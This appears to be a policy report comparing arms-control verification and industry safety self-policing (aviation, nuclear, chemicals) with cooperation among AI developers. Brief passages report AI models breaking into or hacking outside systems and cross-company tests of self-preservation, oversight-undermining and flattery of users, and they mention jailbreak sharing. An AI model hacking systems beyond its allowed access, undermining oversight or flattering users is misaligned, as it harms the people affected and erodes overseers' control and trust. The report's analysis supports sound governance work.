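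An information barrier is a sealed device that measures a warhead, compares the reading with an agreed standard and shows only a green or a red light. The host worries that the device secretly stores the reading, while the inspector worries that a hidden switch always turns the light green. One remedy is for the host to supply two identical devices. The inspector picks one at random for the measurement and takes home the other, which has never been near a warhead, to dismantle. The inspector has a 50% chance of taking home a doctored device if the host has doctored one, and is certain to do so if the host has doctored both.

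In 2014, Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a physical version of a zero-knowledge proof, which never records the secret in the first place. The inspector first chooses a warhead at random from a deployed missile, so that both sides can be confident that it is real. The aim is to show that another object, which the host wants to count as a dismantled warhead, is the same:

1. The host shines neutrons through a warhead onto a set of detectors. Suppose that a real warhead lets 300 neutrons through to the first detector and 700 to the second. These numbers are secret.
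2. Before the measurement, the host secretly preloads the detectors with the opposite numbers, 700 and 300.
3. After a real warhead has been in the beam, both detectors read 1,000. The inspector sees the same number everywhere and learns nothing about the design.
4. A fake that lets 500 neutrons through to each detector gives 1,200 and 800, and the inspector knows that something is wrong.

The host could preload the detectors with 500 and 500 to suit the fake. To prevent this, the host must prepare two sets of detectors in advance, and the inspector randomly chooses which to use on the real warhead and which on the other object. A host that has prepared one set to suit each object will be caught half the time. If they repeat the procedure ten times with new sets, the host's chance of avoiding detection falls below one in a thousand.

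Researchers have since demonstrated the technique with blocks of ordinary metal, but no treaty has used it. It depends on a reference object that both sides accept as genuine. AI companies can compare one copy of a model with another, but they have no agreed example of a safe model to use as the standard.

### Nuclear inspection in 2026

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. It allowed each side up to 18 on-site inspections a year and required both to exchange large amounts of data, according to the European Leadership Network's *Life without the New START Treaty*. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* notes that Russia suspended its participation in the treaty's transparency process in 2023, a year after invading Ukraine.

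Russia offered to respect New START's main limits for another year without verification. Satellites could still have counted silos and bombers, but nobody could have looked inside a missile to count its warheads. President Trump said the offer sounded like a good idea but apparently did not reply before the treaty expired, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. In February 2026, the Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* found no active negotiations on new limits, though the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* mentioned reports that the two governments had agreed to keep talking.

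Iran is the clearest current example of the trade-off. On 12 June 2025, it told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. The IAEA planned to inspect the plant the next day, but Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that morning, and the United States later joined. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reported that 17 months later, the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material.

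Iran has not let inspectors return to any of the bombed sites. In November it argued that the United States, as a member of the IAEA's board, would inevitably learn what inspectors found and might use that information for further attacks (see The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*). The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of stonewalling. Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium, some of it close to weapons grade, remains unaccounted for.

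Both sides may be right, since a government can both fear an attack and have something to hide. Coe and Vaynman suggested that a neutral inspectorate could ease the trade-off by reporting only whether a state was complying, but the state would have to trust the inspectorate to keep its secrets. Iran has asked for assurances that nobody will misuse the information, according to the Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed while it is under threat* (2026). An AI evaluator that works for several rivals will have to earn the same trust, and a single leak could end its access to all of them.

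### Did verification create trust, or follow it?

On one reading of this history, better verification made agreements possible. The superpowers were bitter rivals in both 1964 and 1972, but by 1972 they had better satellites. The factory-gate system let them ban missiles that satellites could not track, and the 1988 experiment settled a technical dispute that had held up a treaty for years. Scher and Thiergart take this view, suggesting that effective verification could be "a catalyst for international agreements" on AI.

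The other reading is that governments accept verification once they have decided to cooperate. Tape measures and weighing scales existed long before 1987, but Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985, was the first Soviet leader to want inspectors using them at the gates of Soviet factories. Vaynman, who co-wrote the 2019 study, argues in her 2026 book on arms control that domestic upheaval, such as a change of leader, can make an agreement possible. States that expect deception may then take a calculated risk on a deal with intensive inspection. The end of New START also supports this reading, because its inspection methods worked well until relations between the two governments collapsed.

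States probably reach agreements when they have the political will, but the available verification methods determine which agreements they can reach. If so, there is a good case for developing methods before anyone has agreed to use them. The American government began Project Vela, a research programme on detecting nuclear tests, in 1959. Its first satellites were nearly ready when the superpowers agreed in 1963 to stop testing in the atmosphere and in space, and went into orbit within days of the treaty taking effect. The staff at AI developers who signed *Pacing the Frontier* asked for something similar.

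The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a sceptical American think tank, argues that the US government is usually slow to act on violations because it wants to protect the arms control process. An AI pact would face the same danger if the companies and officials who had staked their reputations on it also judged whether someone had broken it.

### How far do AI companies resemble armed rivals?

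AI companies face the same trade-off, but inspecting them could expose more. At Votkinsk, the Americans needed only the length of a missile stage, which gave away almost nothing. An inspector checking whether a developer is respecting a limit on the pace of research may have to study its training methods, which its rivals would like to copy.

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, examined how cooperation depends on a technology's mix of civilian and military uses. The two most important factors are how easily inspectors can tell permitted uses from forbidden ones, which determines how closely they have to look, and how deeply the technology is built into everything else its owner does, which determines how many unrelated secrets they will see. Both factors made large warships easier to inspect, but they make AI harder to inspect, because the same chips can serve customers or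 train a forbidden model, and a developer uses them for nearly all its work.

Software is also harder to count than missiles. The inspectors who watched the destruction of 846 American missiles knew those missiles were gone. If a developer deletes a model in front of an inspector, an identical copy may survive on another drive. Inspectors can count chips instead, but they would learn only how much computing a company could do.

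AI changes faster than treaties do. The INF Treaty's inspection system lasted 13 years and came with a joint commission for settling practical problems, such as the size of cargo that Soviet inspectors could check at Magna. In December 1989, 18 months after the treaty took effect, the two sides reduced the minimum length from 3.68 to 3.25 metres. If better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given AI capability by two-thirds each year, then after 18 months a company could stay within an agreed limit on computing and still build a model that would originally have needed five times as much. An AI agreement would therefore need a body that could change the rules within weeks.

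Companies have an easier task in other respects. A state that reveals too much may be invaded, whereas a company usually loses money or customers. A developer can also sue an evaluator who leaks its trade secrets, a remedy Saddam Hussein did not have against the CIA for abusing an inspection. American developers share a government that can demand their records, license their auditors and fine them for lying, so they do not have to rely on retaliating against one another, as the states in Coe and Vaynman's model do.

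Coe and Vaynman also expect open societies to reach agreements more easily, because their rivals already know a lot about them. American AI companies are similarly open, regardless of their wishes. Researchers often move between developers, and California does not enforce contracts that forbid employees to join a competitor.

Most of these advantages disappear between American and Chinese developers, who have no common government or courts. Their governments may also see much more at stake than market share. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that a state might start a war to stop an adversary from building AI that could dominate it. Inspectors who mapped that adversary's data centres would then be identifying targets for an attack. Iran has the same fear about its nuclear sites. Scher and Thiergart mention that chips could reduce this danger by reporting their general location without revealing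 the exact building.

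## When has openness among competitors worked in other industries?

Airlines, nuclear operators and chemical companies have all tried sharing safety information with their competitors. These companies resemble AI developers more closely than armed states do. In the United States, airlines and nuclear plants became much safer while their owners shared information, but chemical companies that joined a voluntary safety programme reduced their pollution no faster than those that stayed out. An experiment in India that changed pollution auditors' incentives helps to explain the difference.

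### Why pilots confess to NASA

In December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. United Airlines had already reported an incident that foreshadowed the crash. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, said it didn't know what to do with the information, according to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots.

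The FAA opened a scheme for reporting aviation safety incidents in 1975. After six months it had received no reports, presumably because the FAA could suspend the licence of a pilot who admitted a mistake. Linda Connell, who later directed the scheme's successor, told AOPA that the pilots' union wanted someone else to receive the reports and proposed NASA, which already studied human error in flying and had no power to punish pilots. NASA has run the successor, the Aviation Safety Reporting System, since 1976, and the FAA pays for it.

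A pilot, air traffic controller or mechanic who makes or sees a mistake can send NASA a report. NASA's analysts may call for details, and they remove names and other identifying facts before adding the report to a public database. If a danger is urgent, they alert the FAA or whoever else can fix it.

In return, a person who reports a mistake gets limited immunity. If the FAA learns of the mistake another way, it can still record a violation but waives the penalty. NASA (2021) lists conditions that stop people from using a report to excuse recklessness. The person must file within ten days and have no FAA violation on record from the previous five years. The immunity does not cover accidents, crimes, deliberate violations or incidents that show incompetence.

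NASA (2017) counted more than 1,485,000 reports and over 6,350 alerts in 41 years. The reports also led to the "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans unnecessary conversation during take-off and landing. But the reports cannot show how common a danger is, because people choose whether to report it. A rise in reports may mean that flying has become more dangerous or that pilots trust NASA more.

Flight recorders can reveal problems that nobody reports. Airlines download data from ordinary flights to check for warning signs such as unsteady approaches to a runway. In 2007 the FAA and several airlines began pooling this kind of data through a system called Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing. MITRE, a non-profit, runs it under rules that forbid using the data to punish people or gain a commercial advantage. An airline can compare its record with the industry average but cannot look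 up a particular competitor's.

American airlines have become far safer. In the late 1990s, the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, a joint government and industry group, set out to cut the risk of death on commercial flights by 80% in ten years. It reported that the risk had fallen 83% by 2008. From February 2009 to January 2025, no American passenger airline, apart from small commuter operators, had a crash that killed more than one person.

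Pooling flight data can explain little of the 83% fall, because it began only in 2007. Airlines also installed better equipment over the same period, including devices that warn pilots of high ground and other aircraft. Sharing probably contributed, since incident reports and joint studies of past accidents helped the industry decide what to fix. Nobody can say how much, because there was no similar group of airlines that didn't share.

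The long run without a major crash ended in January 2025, when an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan Washington National Airport, killing 67 people. Federal investigators found records of more than 15,000 close encounters between helicopters and airliners near the airport since October 2021. The FAA had access to these records but had not moved the helicopter route. As with the TWA crash fifty years earlier, the regulator had not acted on a warning that came from shared information.

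### Nuclear operators grade one another

After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects each plant about every two years. The Oil Spill Commission, which was investigating the Deepwater Horizon disaster, described how INPO worked in *Changing Business as Usual* (2011) and thought it might be a model for offshore drilling.

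An inspection team had about 20 members. A third were permanent INPO staff, a third were on loan from the industry for up to two years, and the rest came from other companies for that one visit. They spent two weeks studying the plant's data and two weeks on site, where they watched operators handle simulated emergencies. INPO posted useful lessons on a private website without naming the plant.

INPO graded each plant from 1 (the best) to 5. Once a year, its president gathered the companies' chief executives in a private room and showed them every plant's grade. The head of a company whose plant got a 4 had to explain it on the spot. INPO congratulated the plants with a 1 at a larger dinner, and a former executive compared a 1 to an Academy Award.

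This made chief executives pay attention. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) quoted Michael Morris, chairman of American Electric Power, as saying that he always knew what was going on at his company's two nuclear reactors but was less clear about two of its coal-fired units.

Operators also have money at stake. Their mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, sees INPO's assessments and charges less to plants with good grades. Under the federal Price-Anderson Act, all reactor operators must help pay if an accident at one plant causes damage beyond what its own insurance covers. Devanney, who writes a blog on nuclear power, argues that operators founded INPO because Three Mile Island made them realise that they were in effect insuring each other. Whether or not that was their motive, such an arrangement would give each operator a reason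 to care about how well the others maintain their plants.

INPO can also turn to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator. Starting in 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, including employees asleep on the job. The owner's response did not satisfy INPO, and the NRC eventually ordered the plant to shut down. An industry panel convened by INPO then condemned the owner's plan to restart the plant, and several top executives lost their jobs.

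The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published in May 2026, includes the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations' (INPO) own account of its current rules. Every company licensed to build or run a commercial nuclear plant is a member. INPO can suspend a member that ignores it, and if it learns of a violation that the operator has not reported to the NRC, it must make sure the violation is reported. INPO keeps its reports on individual plants from the public because it thinks staff would otherwise be less frank, so competitors and insurers learn much more about a plant than the people who live near it.

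Emergency shutdowns at nuclear plants have become much rarer since the 1980s, and the typical plant can now produce more than 93% of its maximum output over a year. In the American Nuclear Society interview *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), Place, an INPO executive, gave the operators "the bulk of the credit" for the improvement. The operators had their own financial reasons to improve. Place estimates that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million. The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island.

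The absence of another meltdown is weaker evidence than it seems. About 100 reactors running for 45 years make 4,500 reactor-years. If the true risk were one meltdown in every 5,000 reactor-years, there would still be a 41% chance of no meltdown in that time. There has also been at least one near miss. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten almost through the lid of the reactor vessel. Both INPO and the NRC had failed to notice the damage. INPO began special reviews of this kind of corrosion the next year.

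INPO's influence over the nuclear industry may be weakening. Camacho (2026) reported in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* that only one of nine companies in a government programme for new reactors had joined INPO's scheme for suppliers. An adviser to one of the others said it was too early to commit. The NRC also plans fewer inspections, partly because its chairman considers the industry's safety culture strong. Fewer inspections may reduce some of the threat of regulation that makes self-policing work.

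Most nuclear operators were local monopolies when they began sharing safety information in 1979, so they had few customers to lose to each other. Some now compete and still share safety information, though they leave out data about power markets. Sharing can evidently survive competition, but AI developers would have to start sharing while already competing intensely.

### The chemical industry marks its own work

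In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The public blamed the whole chemical industry, and the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of it fell from 30% to 14% over the 1980s. The industry's American trade association launched an environmental code, Responsible Care, in 1989. Nash found that trade associations impose such codes only in industries that the public thinks are unsafe, untrustworthy or unable to control themselves.

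Members had to adopt more than 100 management practices, but they chose their own targets. A company could meet a requirement to cut waste by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the assessment. No outsider had to check it. The association had never expelled a member for falling short, partly because antitrust law limits how far competitors may punish each other. One of its board members said its approach was gentle and had no force behind it.

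In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested whether this was enough. They used a public government register to track the toxic emissions of 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996, giving more weight to more poisonous chemicals. They then compared each plant's actual emissions with the amount expected for its size and line of business.

Companies that joined Responsible Care polluted more than similar companies in 1990, and King and Lenox found no sign that joining made them improve faster. In some of their models, members improved more slowly than non-members. That difference was no longer statistically significant when they allowed for lasting differences between companies, so the evidence of harm is weak. The industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by almost half over the decade. A member could therefore have advertised a large improvement that the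 programme did not cause, and only a comparison with non-members would have shown this.

King and Lenox suggested that the programme worked as a smoke screen, letting dirty companies join, look like the others, and then make less effort because the public was watching them less closely. In *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, Lenox (2004) discussed this problem and free riding, in which companies benefit from the industry's better reputation without helping to earn it.

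Emissions are only one measure of safety, and King and Lenox acknowledged that members might have improved more in other ways, such as preparing for accidents. Members might also have appeared to pollute more because they reported their emissions more carefully. The Oil Spill Commission viewed the programme more favourably and credited executives of leading companies with pressing those that lagged behind. But chemical executives had only what each company said about itself, whereas nuclear executives see grades that inspectors gave after weeks of work.

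The industry later brought in outside checks. In Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), it responded to the research by saying that it had replaced the old codes with a new management system and added a security programme with third-party verification. It later required outside certification of members' management systems too. King wrote in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* that, according to a federal government report, his work with Lenox had directly helped Responsible Care to achieve its promise. Certification makes it harder for companies to join in name only. But certifiers mainly check that a company has a proper system for managing pollution, so a certificate does not by itself show that pollution has fallen.

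### Auditors whom the factory cannot choose

An outside auditor adds little if the company can pick a lenient one. The Indian state of Gujarat requires many highly polluting factories to hire private auditors, who measure their emissions three times a year and report to the state regulator. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a different arrangement in a two-year experiment with 473 factories.

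Late in the experiment, engineers repeated some of the measurements at factories still under the existing system. They found that auditors had falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit, many of them just below it. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but an honest audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors probably never took the measurements.

For a randomly chosen half of the factories, Duflo and colleagues made four changes:

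1. They assigned each factory an auditor at random.
2. They paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a common pool.
3. Engineers re-checked a random 20% of the auditor's readings without warning.
4. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

False reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, because their incentives differed rather than their skill or character. Re-checking only a fifth of the readings still deters falsification, because if an auditor falsifies ten, there is an 89% chance that the engineers will re-check at least one of them.

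Factories under the new system also cut their average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how much readings normally vary). Almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely rose, because honest reports changed what factories did only where the regulator was likely to act on them. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a factory exceeded the limit more than tenfold, but in fewer than 10% of cases where a factory exceeded it by less than half.

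The evidence on false reports is stronger than the evidence on pollution because the pollution result depends partly on a few very dirty factories in the comparison group. Capping the most extreme 1% of readings reduces the estimated fall in pollution to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues could not determine which of the four changes mattered most, though auditors reported noticeably higher pollution as soon as their pay depended on accuracy. They also warned that the re-checkers might start colluding with auditors if the system ran longer.

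### Which conditions recur?

| | Aviation reporting | Nuclear power | Responsible Care before certification | Gujarat experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Do companies share a reputation?** | Partly | Yes | Yes | Not much |
| **What protects people who are candid?** | Limited immunity; NASA removes names | INPO keeps its reports confidential | Little | Nothing for factories; auditors' pay did not depend on pleasing them |
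| **Who collects or checks the information?** | NASA | INPO staff and people from other companies | Each company checks itself | Randomly assigned auditors, then re-checkers |
| **Who pays for this?** | Government | All members jointly | Each company | A common pool |
| **Who can punish?** | The FAA | The NRC | The association, which never expelled anyone | The state regulator |

Fear for a shared reputation gives companies a reason to start a programme, but it does not ensure that the programme works. Chemical companies were very afraid for their reputation after Bhopal, but they could repair it by persuading the public that they had improved, whether or not they had. The Gujarat factories cut pollution without this fear.

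The more successful cases differed from Responsible Care in three ways. Someone outside the company received or checked the information, that person's pay did not depend on the company's approval, and a regulator could act on serious violations. Protection for candour matters most when people are reporting their own mistakes, as in aviation, and less when an auditor can measure a factory's emissions.

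Four cases cannot prove a rule, and people tend to write about the successes. Suppose that fear of shared blame motivates 80% of all industry safety programmes but has no effect on whether they succeed. About 80% of the successful programmes will still have that motive, and someone who studies only those may think it caused their success. Much of the praise for INPO also comes from INPO itself, its members and officials who rely on it.

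The Oil Spill Commission described two failures that get less attention. In 2004, the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. The agency's chairman ended the programme during the 2008 financial crisis, calling it "fundamentally flawed". Electric utilities persuaded the government to rely on their own plan for storing toxic coal ash. In 2008, an earthen dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of the ash.

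The dam belonged to the Tennessee Valley Authority, which also runs nuclear plants and is a member of INPO. It faced peer inspections, grades and a strong regulator in its nuclear business, but a voluntary plan in another part of its business. The accident is a reason to doubt that a company's general attitude to safety explains the difference, though one accident is not a controlled comparison.

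### Do AI developers meet these conditions?

AI developers have some of the nuclear operators' reasons to care about each other's mistakes, since an accident at one could bring new rules for all of them. But a customer who loses faith in one developer can switch to another, so a developer may also gain from a rival's scandal. Mutual insurance would strengthen their shared interest in preventing accidents. Suppose five developers agreed to split the cost of any accident equally, and one had a 1% chance each year of causing $10 billion in damage. Halving that chance would save each of the five an average of $10 million a year, which would give the other four a reason to pay for inspections.

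People who report mistakes have less protection in AI than in aviation. California protects certain AI company staff who report catastrophic dangers, but an engineer who accidentally leaves a test environment open to the internet gets no leniency for telling an outsider. A neutral office like the one NASA runs for aviation could collect such reports and warn other developers. Such warnings help, since Anthropic found three break-ins by its models only after OpenAI's announcement prompted it to search its records. Developers already exchange some safety information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, but its members are competitors, so it is not a neutral recipient. Anonymity would also be harder to protect than in aviation, because there are thousands of airline captains but only a handful of companies that train frontier models.

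Some evaluators have independent funding, but developers still choose who evaluates them and sometimes pay for the evaluation. Developers could copy much of the Gujarat system by paying into a common pool and letting a public body assign the auditors. Re-checking the auditors' results would be harder than in Gujarat, where engineers typically returned about ten days after the auditor and measured the same pollutants in the same places. An AI developer may have changed its model or its monitoring by then, and there is no agreed measure of how safe either is.

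The regulator in reserve is the least developed of these conditions. State laws allow fines, and the Commerce Department showed in June 2026 that it could force Anthropic to withdraw two models. But no American agency routinely inspects AI developers against a published safety standard and can stop their work if they fail, as the NRC can with a nuclear plant. Without such an agency, an AI version of INPO would have to rely on peer pressure, which was not enough to make members of the chemical industry's self-regulation program cut pollution faster than non-members.

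## What have AI companies shared with and promised each other so far?

AI developers have cooperated on safety since at least July 2023, when OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic set up the Frontier Model Forum. They have since shared warnings, tested each other's models, promised common controls and compared how fast their models are improving. They have not agreed on a limit to the pace of development. The main arrangements, in order of date, are:

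| Arrangement | Companies | Kind of cooperation | Who can check | If a company breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum agreement, March 2025 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | Sharing findings | Members can check what they receive | Unknown, because the text is secret |
| Tests of each other's models, summer 2025 | Anthropic, OpenAI | Mutual testing | Each company checked the other | Either could end access |
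| Talks on a standards body, 2026 | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | Common standards | The new body | Not settled when the talks became public |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | Common standards | Auditors who report to each company's board | No legal penalty |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Ten, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI | Sharing alerts, some outside testing | Outside testers, "where appropriate" | No deadlines or risk limits to enforce |
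| Exchange of training data, November and December 2026 | Anthropic, OpenAI | Groundwork for pacing | Nobody has the job yet | Nothing to break yet |

### Warnings between members

All the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an information-sharing agreement in March 2025. Meserole (2026), the Forum's executive director, listed the six members in testimony to Congress. xAI and the Chinese developers are not among them. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes three kinds of information that members may share:

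- flaws in models, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards)
- threats from people trying to steal or tamper with models
- worrying capabilities, such as helping to make biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting without human direction.

Sharing is voluntary, and only members receive the information. The agreement does not cover how much a company spends on safety, whether it follows its own safety framework or how fast it is developing AI.

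Nearly everything the public knows about how members use the agreement comes from the Forum itself. In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had shared security flaws, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures, and that this had helped them make their models safer. The Forum had also used the channel to develop test questions and guidance for requests that could serve either research or an attack. It planned a trial with frontier developers outside the Forum. But it did not publish how many warnings members had sent, which members sent them, or any example of a danger they had averted. NASA, by contrast, counts the reports and alerts in its aviation scheme and puts the reports in a public database.

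*The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, a comment on an online forum, points out that the full agreement is not public, so outsiders cannot tell how the Forum enforces it, if at all. Enforcement matters less here than it would for a limit on the pace of AI development, because a company that receives a jailbreak can test it on its own models within minutes. But it cannot tell what other members are withholding, and a member that shares nothing still receives what the others share.

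The same comment suggests that a private channel could lead companies to share more safety research, since their lawyers and press officers may let rivals read research they would not want published. Legal worries probably still limit what members share. In a May 2026 paper on sharing information and reporting incidents, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) called for clearer protections to encourage sharing.

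*Frontier Model Forum*, a web article, relays a Bloomberg report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed in April 2026 to use the Forum to share ways of detecting Chinese companies that copy their models by training on the models' answers. This protects the companies' own products as well as the public, so it is weak evidence that they would also share something embarrassing. Anthropic responded to OpenAI's public announcement about Hugging Face by searching its records for break-ins by its own models. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI had warned the Forum's members earlier.

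### Anthropic and OpenAI test each other's models

In early summer 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran some of their own safety tests on the other's public models. They published the results in August in two reports, both titled *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic–OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*. Each company sent its tests over the internet, and the other switched off some of the safeguards around its models.

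Anthropic tested whether four OpenAI models and its own models flattered users, helped with misuse, tried to preserve themselves or could undermine human oversight. In simulated settings, it found OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini at least as well aligned overall as its own models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help people who wanted to do harm. All the models from both companies except o3 flattered users to some degree.

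In OpenAI's tests, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 did well at putting a developer's instructions above a user's, but resisted jailbreaks less well than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. The Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of difficult factual questions. OpenAI's models declined less often but made up more answers.

Both companies published some results that favoured their rival, which makes the reports more credible than either company's praise of itself. But the companies warned that the comparisons were inexact, partly because each knew its own models much better. The exercise also covered only models already on sale.

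The arrangement also depended on access that either company could withdraw. TechCrunch reported in *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models* (2025) that Anthropic had since cut off another OpenAI team's access to Claude, accusing OpenAI of breaking Anthropic's ban on using Claude to improve competing products. OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba said the cutoff was unrelated to the safety testing. Researchers at both companies told TechCrunch they wanted to do more such testing.

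Elon Musk of xAI was still calling for mutual testing a year later, so it had apparently not become routine. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reported that he wanted OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and three or four leading Chinese companies to let rivals test their models before release. If xAI and three Chinese companies took part, each of the eight companies would have to open its unreleased models to seven competitors, which would take 56 separate arrangements. With one shared tester, eight arrangements would be enough.

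### A self-regulator like Wall Street's

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a shared tester in July 2026. His model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body funded by American brokerage firms. FINRA writes rules for the firms, inspects them, and can fine or expel them. The law requires nearly every firm that sells securities to the public to belong to FINRA, so expulsion can end a firm's business. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government regulator, oversees FINRA and approves its rules.

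The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were discussing a standards body before Amodei published his plan for pacing in September. Rubio-Licht, citing CNN, adds that Hassabis's essay prompted the talks and that the new body would test advanced models before deployment. The companies were therefore discussing common standards before they had any standing arrangement for checking one another.

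Tests before release would miss models that a company uses only internally, unless the new body also counted internal use as deployment. Membership is a harder problem, because an AI company that failed a test could leave a voluntary body, whereas a brokerage firm cannot leave the body that oversees it. The new body would then have little more power over its members than the chemical industry's association had over its own.

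Miranda Bogen, who directs the governance lab at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers cannot change companies' behaviour without agreed measurements, a way to tell the right people about a failed test, and a rule that companies must fix what the testers find.

### Four layers of control at the White House

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after the term that Trump prefers to "artificial intelligence". Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. Companies that train and deploy frontier models are to set up four layers of control:

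1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including the risks of cyberattacks and of biological and chemical weapons. It also makes sure that its models do not hack into other systems.
2. **An internal checking team.** A team inside the company confirms that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. **An outside auditor or evaluator.** An independent organisation assesses whether the controls work.
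4. **A committee of the board.** Independent directors receive reports from everyone in the other three layers and make sure that the company fixes what they find.

Banks organise their risk management in much the same way. The outside auditor reports to the company's own directors, who may be able to act on the findings, but the accord gives rivals no right to see the report. The accord fits on one page, which leaves a lot of room for interpretation. One company could give its auditor an employee's access for a year and another could hire a consultant for a week, and both could say that they had an outside auditor.

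The fourth layer is meant to solve a problem that was in the news that day. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), *The New York Times* had just reported that OpenAI executives brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is right, a committee of independent directors could have overruled the executives, provided that the warnings reached it.

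The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. The text says that laws may eventually be sensible. Amodei signed the accord but called it only "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, presented it as the companies accepting responsibility.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards for AI safety. This promise may matter more than the four layers, because it gives competitors a recognised occasion to negotiate. OpenAI soon cited it when proposing a common limit on training.

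### The Paris Call

On 9 November, six weeks after the White House accord, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) names France and Canada among the countries, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft among the companies. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

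The signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. Rivals can rely little on the promise of outside testing, because a company that refuses it can say that testing was not appropriate.

Google and Meta, two of the largest American developers, stayed out of the Paris Call for reasons that are unclear. They had accepted outside auditors in Washington, so they cannot object to outside checking in general. Because they did not join the Call, they have no duty under it to send alerts, though both can still share warnings through the Frontier Model Forum.

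### How fast are the models improving?

Companies that want to limit the pace of AI development need a way to measure it. In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed measuring how much of the AI research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic estimated that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

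OpenAI proposed something easier to calculate. On 22 November, its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published a measure of the company's progress in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The model gives a probability to every token that might come next. If *p*ᵢ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, its loss over *N* tokens is

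loss = −(1/*N*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*_N),

and its perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A lower loss means better predictions.

OpenAI measures its models' loss on some of its own code that it keeps out of the training data. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and models began to solve open mathematical problems when it reached about 0.76. Assuming natural logarithms, the geometric mean of the probability that the models gave the right token rose from 37% to 47%. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects the next set of new abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, or a probability of about 50%.

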